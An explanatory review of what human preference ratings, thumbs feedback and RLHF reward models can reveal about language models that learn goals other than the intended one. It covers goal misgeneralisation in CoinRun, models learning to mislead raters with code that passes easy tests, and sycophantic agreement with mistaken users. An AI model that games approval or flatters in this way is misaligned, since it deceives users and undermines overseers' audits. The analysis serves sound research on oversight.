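# What human preference ratings and user feedback can and cannot reveal about divergent learned goals

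## What do human ratings measure, and what is a divergent goal?

A human preference rating is a person's judgement that one answer from an AI model is better than another, or their score for a single answer. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect these ratings from paid workers and the public. They use the ratings to train models and to check whether a trained model behaves as it should. User feedback is a looser signal that people give while using a product, such as by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by continuing to use the product.

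Developers turned to ratings because their intended goal, such as giving correct and useful answers, is hard to write down as a formula, while people can often recognise a good answer. Training on ratings produces a model whose answers people rate highly, but more than one aim would have that effect. The model may aim to be correct, or it may have learned another aim, such as winning approval, that earns the same ratings on most questions. That other aim is a divergent learned goal if it explains the model's behaviour across situations better than the intended goal does and leads to different behaviour in some of them.

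### From a vote to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it further on example answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, often one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's interface. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

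People are too slow and too expensive to score every answer that a model writes during training. The team therefore trained a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out one number, r(x, y). What ties these numbers to votes is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference in reward into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning the vote, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward model by making the votes people cast as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)) over all the pairs. Because only differences matter, adding the same constant to every reward changes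 nothing, so a reward is not a grade on an absolute scale. The formula also does not include people's reasons for voting, so choosing an answer because it is more accurate counts the same as choosing it because it is more flattering.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

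average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty and the harder the push towards high reward. The exact solution gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(β·r(x, y)), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start and whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1 the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 3 about 20 times. A slight lean in the ratings can thus become a strong lean in the model.

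Developers use the penalty because they do not fully trust the reward. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward a proxy at best, which training can over-optimise. He also describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages. Developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks with checkable results, and Lambert thinks preference training contributes mainly to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify. Direct preference optimisation, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) summarises it, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, but this does not change what information the human votes contain. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons with the model's own critiques of its answers against written principles.

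### Who rates, and what they know

Ratings come from people in quite different positions. The roughly 40 contractors who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions. They gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts or harmful advice. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess from the text what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues name this as a possible source of error. They also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because the question required too much speculation about what people would do with the answer. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

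A user who clicks thumbs-up, by contrast, knows what she wanted and may have tried the advice, but she normally sees only one answer, has no instructions, and need not click at all. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found thumbs feedback on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, in nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers at Google. They add that this feedback records how the user perceived the answer, so a plausible but subtly wrong answer can satisfy her and a correct one can annoy her. For Claude, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024, with the caveat that people who click are a self-selected group and may be rating unusual conversations. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Claude's answers please people in general.

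Public comparison sites come closer to an experiment. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. The visitor knows her own question but has no training as a rater and no instructions on what should count as better. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site's operators had gathered over 3 million votes, which they turn into a ranking with methods that include the Bradley-Terry formula, here used to score each model rather than each answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported good agreement between these votes and expert raters' judgements.

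Ratings depend on how the question is asked as well as on who answers it. Chen and colleagues analyzed about 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole sample. The share rose within the same voters as well as among newcomers. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Like a "both are bad" vote, a thumbs-down judges a response against the user's own standard rather than against another response, so a rise in thumbs-down clicks doesn't necessarily mean that a model has got worse.

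In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt about whether a rating always expresses a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters who do have firm views may still be judging different things, since "helpful" can mean informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of harm judgements, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. They accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect stable preferences. Their doubt applies most to value-laden questions, where developers often most want to know what people think.

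### True quality, approval and predicted approval

Even when raters are careful and consistent, three quantities need separate names. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides a clear example of each. True quality is what the developers want, such as a program that works. Human approval is what people judge to be good in the time they have. Predicted approval is the score that training uses in place of a person's rating.

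In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the unit tests for its problem, about 34 on average. Computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. In a pilot study the students had mostly written a few simple tests, so the researchers imitated them in training by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different students' verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49. Reward models are usually judged by how well they predict human verdicts, and by that standard this reward was good. Training on it raised human approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed their correctness.

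The gap between predicted and actual approval is a prediction error by the reward model. More ratings can shrink it, and people who read the resulting answers will often notice that something is wrong. But when approval itself differs from true quality, more ratings of the same kind only train the reward model to reproduce the raters' mistake more exactly, and people who read the answers make the same mistake again.

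Developers have used ratings both as a training target and as an audit, meaning a check on whether a model behaves as intended. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on their contractors' rankings and then used contractors' preferences as their main measure of success, although they also evaluated on prompts from customers outside the training data, brought in a second group of raters, and tested truthfulness separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update in which the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training reward, then looked at user reactions again in a trial before release. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users when the facts or their interests called for correction. A rating can work fairly well as a training target, by pushing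 the model in a good direction, and still fail as an audit, because an audit has to give different results for a model with the intended goal and a model with some other goal.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration that a model can learn a goal other than the intended one involved no human raters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. In every training level it lay at the far right, against a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

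During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves, so scores from those levels could not distinguish the two goals. Scores from the new levels were also easy to misread. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of levels with the coin moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. The 59% is therefore weak evidence that the agent wanted the coin and sometimes failed to get it. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training helped a great deal, even when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent whose training coins lay anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere.

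CoinRun differs from chatbot training because its reward was correct. Agents earned points for reaching the coin, so an agent that ran past it lost points as soon as the levels changed. In RLHF, the reward predicts approval. A model that pursues approval loses no reward when approval and correctness diverge, because ratings follow approval, and collecting more ratings in new situations may not expose it. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is correct but the agent learns something else, from reward misspecification, where the reward itself is wrong. "Divergent learned goal" covers both, because in either case the model learns a goal its developers did not intend.

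### Inferring a goal, and telling it from a habit

Langosco and colleagues inferred the CoinRun agent's goal, "go right", from its behaviour; they did not observe the goal directly. The agent could also have been heading for the wall at the end of each level, so they built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. It went through and kept going right in all 114 cases. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Two components of the same agent had learned to favour different things, and the description "go right" is based on the agent's behaviour.

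More recent work treats a goal as a compact description of behaviour that can be tested by whether it predicts new choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour in mazes, then placed each agent in 276 new environments containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. For each agent, they fitted one score per object on part of the data, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs. The training had not required the agents to be that consistent. Results from toy mazes don't show whether language models are as consistent, but the method shows that evidence for a goal should come from many situations and from predictions that could have failed.

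Some regular behaviour can be explained without a goal. A habit is a fixed response to a cue, regardless of the outcome, whereas behaviour directed at a goal changes with the circumstances to reach the same result. Langosco and colleagues drew a similar line in a small grid world by comparing how probable an observed path was for an agent pursuing one of a list of possible goals and for an agent carrying out a fixed set of responses. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that travelled to the wrong place from any starting point, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger settings, so it cannot readily be used to test a chatbot.

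A learned goal is easiest to confuse with a habit when the behavior is agreeing with the user. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that training increases agreement with false beliefs when answers that agree tend to get higher reward. Their proof treats agreement as a property of answers and does not require that the model aim at anyone's approval. A model that agrees too much may therefore be seeking approval or may only have a habit of agreeing, and finding out which requires testing it with more than one kind of user. For example, two users could hold the same mistaken belief, but one would resent correction while the other has asked for blunt criticism and would welcome it.

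| What the model has learned | User who would resent correction | User who would welcome correction |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal: be correct and useful | Corrects | Corrects |
| Divergent goal: win approval | Agrees | Corrects |
| Habit: agree with the user | Agrees | Agrees |

An approval-seeking model gives the same answer as a merely agreeable one when the user resents correction, and does just what the developers intended when the user welcomes correction.

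## Which divergences can a rater see in a single answer?

Suppose a company asks people to vote between answers from an approval-seeking model and answers from a model that aims to be correct. The vote reveals nothing about their goals when the user welcomes correction, because both models then correct the mistake. Even when their answers differ, the vote helps only if the rater can tell which answer is right and cares about it. A rating counts against a divergent goal when four conditions hold:

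1. The intended goal and the divergent goal lead to different answers on a prompt that someone rates.
2. The difference shows in the text that the rater reads.
3. The rater recognises the difference for what it is, for example an error in one of the answers.
4. The rater marks the divergent answer down for it.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A model that flatters only surgeons goes unnoticed if no rater sees a surgeon's prompt. If a model deletes a file and doesn't mention it, the rater finds nothing in the text to object to. A rater who knows no chemistry can miss a wrong equation, and one who spots the mistake may still choose that answer because it is friendlier.

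Someone who sees only one answer, as with a thumbs-up button, also has nothing to compare it with. If the answer leaves out a safety warning, the rater will notice only if they already know that one belongs there. A second answer that included the warning would make the omission obvious.

### How much a vote can reveal

In a made-up example, two models answer the same prompts, one with the intended goal and one with a divergent goal, and raters choose between their answers. The goals lead to different answers on a share f of the prompts. On those prompts, raters prefer the intended answer with probability d, the detection rate, which depends on whether they can see the difference, recognise it and care about it. On the other prompts, the two answers are equally good and the votes split evenly.

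Count +1 for each vote that the intended model wins and −1 for each vote it loses. The evenly split votes cancel out. The others average d − (1 − d), or 2d − 1, so the intended goal's average advantage per vote is

f(2d − 1)

If the goals separate on one prompt in ten (f = 0.1), the detection rate has these effects:

| Detection rate d | Average advantage per vote | Share of votes the intended model wins |
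|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.06 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.35 | −0.03 | 48.5% |

With 10,000 votes, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. An advantage of +0.06 is six standard errors above zero, which is hard to attribute to chance. An advantage of −0.03 is three standard errors below zero, but it favors the wrong model. A million votes would shrink the standard error to 0.001 without correcting the sign, so the company would become more confident that the divergent model is better.

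Inattention alone cannot push the detection rate below one half. Suppose raters recognise the flaw with probability p and always mark it down when they do, and that otherwise they pick the intended answer with probability g. The detection rate is then d = p + (1 − p)g. If raters who miss the flaw choose at random, g is 0.5 and d is at least 0.5, however rarely anyone notices the flaw. For d to fall to 0.35 when raters spot one flaw in ten, g has to be about 0.28. Something other than inattention, such as the divergent answer's confidence or flattery, must then be drawing the raters who miss the flaw to that answer.

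Agreement between raters does not show whether the detection rate d is above or below one half. If two raters each independently choose the more popular answer with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a q of about 0.84. The raters would agree equally often whether the popular answer was the intended one, with d at about 0.84, or the divergent one, with d at about 0.16.

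### What raters catch when they compare answers

Ratings had their clearest early success with GPT-3's frequent failure to do what a prompt asked. Ouyang and colleagues reported that contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. The failure was easy for raters to detect because the two models behaved differently on many ordinary prompts, and raters needed no special knowledge to see which one had done the task.

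*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) breaks such votes down by what the answers contain. It distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired answers differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict how people vote. The paper represents the difference in meaning between two answers as a list of numbers. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks that list into 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates the feature's effect on the vote while holding answer length constant.

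Raters can't vote on a difference that the answers don't contain. For two of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 different models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, so the answers differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice or the environment. A model that slanted its advice towards one set of values might therefore stand out in Community Alignment but go unnoticed in PRISM.

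Movva and colleagues report each effect as the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning between pairs where it has the feature and pairs where its rival does. If the answers appear in random order, this change equals 2w − 1, where w is how often the answer with the feature wins. When the feature marks the intended answer, w is the detection rate, and the figure can be used directly in the formula above.

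In Community Alignment, a direct, on-topic answer gained 36 points, winning about 68% of the time. In PRISM, where many prompts concerned contentious subjects, an answer that declined to give any opinion lost 14 points. Answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question also lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' votes. Raters therefore notice irrelevance and evasion, but individual votes are noisy. With a 14-point effect, 43 votes in 100 still go to the worse answer. If the goals produce this difference on only one prompt in ten, it takes about 20,000 votes for the resulting advantage to reach twice its standard error. If they produce it on every prompt, it takes about 200.

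Layout can matter more to raters than relevance. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs rather than bullet points lost 48 points, and on Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type gained 19 points. Preferring a list is legitimate when it is easier to use, but a model could also raise its ratings by improving the look of its answers without changing their content.

Whether a willingness to help with anything wins or loses a model votes depends on who the raters are. On Chatbot Arena, refusals lost 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. Raters who dislike refusals will catch a model that turns down harmless requests. But in the pairs where this feature was strongest, the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. If the developers want the model to refuse such requests, a 31-point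 loss implies a detection rate of about 0.35, the figure that gave the wrong sign in the example. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points.

Movva and colleagues also trained a reward model on the Arena votes. It picked the safe answer on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, where guessing would give 25%. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the test. Collecting more Arena votes of the same kind would not have had the same effect.

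These effects are correlations, and a feature that predicts votes need not be what voters care about. An ordinary reward model predicts votes better than chance, and the named features account for only about 67% of that improvement, so some of what people respond to is still undescribed. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because correctness might dominate the votes there. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well raters catch plain errors.

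Errors that anyone can check are the easiest for a rater to see. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces an example from PRISM in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The user chose GPT-4's answer. General knowledge or a quick search was enough to find the mistake, but GPT-4's answer was also longer and more cautious, so we can't tell from this one vote whether the user rewarded accuracy, detail or caution. Errors can be more convincing in harder material, as they were for the students who judged programs.

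### What users reveal by carrying on the conversation

Users rarely press a feedback button, but they often react in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such reactions in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. It counted praise as positive feedback, while negative feedback included rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and asking for something the answer had left out. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. That is far more frequent than the thumbs clicks in Google's logs, though the definition is broad enough to count a request to label a chart's axis as dissatisfaction with the first version.

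Praise was rare and a poor guide to quality. The prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi read through examples and found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused. Some LMSYS users praised a model to encourage it while they tried to get round its safety training. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would therefore reinforce some answers to requests it should refuse.

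Complaints were more useful as a sign that something was wrong with an answer. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both collections, and their share was about the same whether the user complained, gave praise or did neither. This suggests that most complaints are about unsatisfactory attempts at a task. It is compatible with refusals losing heavily on Chatbot Arena, where the voter may have had a compliant answer beside the refusal. One weakness is that the larger comparisons relied on a language model to find the feedback. When checked against the researchers' own labels for whole conversations, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was real.

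Using users' complaints to revise training data did not reliably produce better models either. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or with the complaint in view, and trained smaller models on the results. They also trained models on fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 on a benchmark of short questions after training on complaint-based rewrites, and 6.19 after training on the random sample. On a benchmark of longer, more detailed requests, it scored 23.4 with the rewrites and 28.7 with the random sample. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that learning to guess at unstated wishes makes a model follow clear instructions less closely.

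Continued use is a weaker signal still, because people carry on a conversation for many reasons. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared chatbots that favoured replies likely to prolong the conversation or prompt some other reaction. One of the versions built for long conversations led the baseline by 12 points in annotators' overall judgements. But optimising for such signals also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Optimising for whether the user replied at all produced the most controversial ones, possibly because provocation draws a response. Combining conversation length with signs of joy reduced the share of controversial messages to 8.5%, half the baseline's 17%. A rater comparing two replies can easily see that one is rude, even though optimising for user replies may favour it.

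### Different goals that fit the same votes

Even careful votes on visible differences can fit more than one goal. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The votes fit the rules "stick to the question" and "avoid the environment" equally well. Similarly, the HH-RLHF votes against uncertain answers fit both "give a useful answer where you can" and "never admit doubt". The first two rules would favour different answers to a question about sustainable travel, and the second two would do so on a question that nobody can answer.

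A quantity is partially identifiable when data can narrow it down but cannot determine its exact value, however much data there is. Rewards are partially identifiable under the Bradley-Terry formula, because adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change any predicted vote. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this constant may differ from prompt to prompt. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same votes as rewards of −7 and −8, so comparisons alone cannot show that both answers to a prompt are bad. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) obtains a unique reward function by assuming that the reward for one reference answer is already known.

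This ambiguity does no harm in training, because adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt multiplies the weights of all the answers by the same factor. That factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test, under which ambiguity is acceptable if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

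Missing comparisons are more serious. Imagine four answers to one prompt, two honest (A and B) and two flattering (C and D). Raters compare A with B and C with D, but never an honest answer with a flattering one. Adding 10 to the rewards of C and D changes none of the predicted votes, yet it can turn a model that would choose A into one that almost always flatters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if a Bradley-Terry model can represent people's preferences, fitting it to unlimited data recovers the true vote probabilities for the pairs that people compared. If it cannot represent them, the fit is a compromise in which frequently compared pairs carry the most weight.

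For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly what remains open. In their setting, an agent in situation s takes action a, arrives in situation s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. A person compares complete runs and makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, choosing wrongly more often when two runs are close in value. With unlimited comparisons, two kinds of change to the reward remain undetectable. One replaces R with

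R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each situation and is the same for all starting situations. The agent gains an amount on entering a situation and gives it back on leaving. Over a complete run everything cancels except −Φ at the start, so all runs shift by the same amount and the best behaviour stays the same.

The other undetectable change is to the rewards for steps that no run can reach from the starting situations. These rewards can take any value. For example, comparisons between runs through CoinRun's training levels would be consistent with any reward in a level where the coin has been moved. According to Skalse and colleagues, the values a learned reward assigns in such unfamiliar situations depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend a pattern in one way rather than another.

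More flexible comparisons narrow the possibilities. Skalse and colleagues show that if people can compare any fragments of behaviour, starting from any situation, their choices determine the reward for every possible step. This requires raters who make mistakes, and who make them more often on close calls, because their error rates reveal how large the differences in reward are. A rater who always picks the better fragment reveals only the order. The size of the differences matters when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that A is better than B and B is better than C does not settle whether B is better than an even chance of A or C.

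All these results assume unlimited data and raters whose mistakes follow the formula exactly, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in practice. The results also concern only the reward, and CoinRun showed that even a correct reward does not determine what the trained model learns to pursue.

Reward models trained on real preference data show the same ambiguity. The 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) were nearly equally accurate on test data resembling their training data, but they diverged on different data, especially when they started from language models whose initial training used different random seeds. Language models trained on one of these reward models became tuned to its particular way of scoring answers. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answers differently, with an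 average variance above 4, or a typical spread of about 2 points. A 2-point difference between two answers moves the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one from 50% to 88%. A check confirmed that the models did not merely differ by a constant, which would not have affected comparisons between answers.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

A reward model can also predict votes well and still produce a bad language model. Its average error may be small on the answers people happened to rate, but training pushes the language model toward whichever answers score highest, and the reward model may be wrong about those.

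In an invented example, the starting model answers a prompt soundly 99.9% of the time and harmfully 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for a sound answer and −2 for the harmful one. The reward model scores sound answers correctly but gives the harmful one +4. Its average error over the starting model's answers is only 0.006. About one test pair in 500 would include the harmful answer, so the mistake would barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy. Training multiplies the harmful answer's weight by e^(4β), which raises its probability to about 5% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 3. At β = 3, the average predicted reward has risen to nearly 4, while the average true reward has fallen from almost 0 to almost −2.

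Collecting more ratings of the starting model's answers may not solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting model's answers fits worse as training changes what the language model writes. Even unlimited ratings of the original answers and unlimited training may then fail to produce the best model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to accompany it in the rated data. In its two-answer example, the reward looks predictive during training, but RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers.

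In experiments, a reward model's accuracy is also only loosely linked to the quality of the language model it helps to train. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, where reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight strong reward models with accuracy scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The language models trained with them by reinforcement learning scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on other benchmarks, and the one trained with the least accurate reward model scored highest. These final scores are too close for their order to mean much, but a 13-point lead in accuracy brought no visible benefit.

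Part of the explanation is that accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a reward model separates good answers from bad ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of the rewards across the starting model's answers was strongly correlated with how much the reward rose during training, while accuracy alone sometimes was not. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the likely answers nearly the same score, which gives training only a weak signal. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how far training on the votes will move a model away from a divergent goal.

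### Caught, missed or rewarded

Many divergences do not have a fixed place in the table below. For example, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that votes favoured agreement with a mistaken user in some datasets and types of claim and counted against it in others.

| What the model does | What ratings usually do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the instruction or drifts off topic | Catch it | The prompt shows what the user asked for |
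| Writes incoherently | Catch it | The fault is visible without special knowledge |
| Is rude or provocative | Catch it in direct comparisons; continued use can reward it | A provoked user may keep replying |
| Refuses harmless requests | Catch it | The refusal gives the user nothing to work with |
| Makes a plain factual error | Catch it if the rater knows the fact or checks | The evidence is easy to find |
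| Helps with harmful requests | Catch or reward it | Some groups of raters penalise compliance and others penalise refusal |
| Relies on attractive layout in place of better content | Often reward it | Layout is easier to judge than substance |
| Agrees with a mistaken user | Catch, miss or reward it | The result varies with the claim and with who votes |
| Makes a convincing error in a specialist subject | Miss or reward it | The rater cannot recognise the error |
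| Causes harm through unseen actions or later consequences | Miss it | The harm does not appear in the rated text |
| Misbehaves only with rare users or in unrated situations | Miss it | Few or no votes cover the cases where the goals differ |

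## Do thumbs-up and preference votes reward flattery?

When a user states a mistaken belief, models often give the pleasing answer instead of the correct one. The usual explanation is that people vote for pleasing answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues made an influential case for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in human votes. As Shapira and colleagues summarise the result, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even with truthfulness and other qualities held constant.

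The explanation combines three claims: that votes favour agreement, that training amplifies this preference, and that votes are the main source of sycophancy. One can be true without the others. For example, votes might favour agreement too weakly to matter, or a model might already agree with almost everyone before any votes enter its training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) object in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have often repeated the explanation without testing models from earlier stages of training.

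### Telling flattery from deserved agreement

Votes for answers that agree with the user would not show that people reward flattery, because users are often right. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call an answer sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as an opinion or a bid for praise; the answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the answer less truthful, critical or complete than it should be. Sympathy for an upset user is not sycophantic by this rule, since it need not make the answer less accurate. Praise for a business plan can be sycophantic, even if every sentence is true, when the answer leaves out an obvious risk.

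A rater who reads only one answer cannot tell whether the user's opinion changed it. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that she thinks it does. If the model answers yes, it may be deferring to her, or it may have the fact wrong and would give anyone the same answer. To find out, someone has to ask the question again without her opinion.

At Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an automated grader for inappropriate agreement. A language model first labels the user's claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based, or unverifiable because it concerns a private experience. It then rates how agreeable the answer is, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement. The grader flags an answer when the claim calls for correction and the answer doesn't challenge it enough, so endorsing a valid claim is not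 flagged. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples, and five experts' agreed labels on 92 of 99 others. It does not repeat the question without the user's claim, so it also flags answers that agree only because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

### How strongly votes lean towards agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the grader on 41,783 conversations from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment in which the user had made a claim. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the one people preferred was more, equally or less agreeable than the other. The margin is the "more" share minus the "less" share. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes ties.

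| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Preferences therefore lean toward more agreeable answers, but only weakly. Two other graders' results showed the same direction. *ELEPHANT* (2026), by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, had earlier analyzed four datasets and also found slightly more flattery and validation in preferred answers than in rejected ones. Unlike the result from Sharma and colleagues, the margins in the table are raw comparisons, so more agreeable answers may win partly because they are better in other ways.

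The overall margin also mixes users who were right with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report it separately for different kinds of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
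| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Votes for agreeing with a valid claim support the intended behaviour. But a reward model trained mostly on such votes may learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

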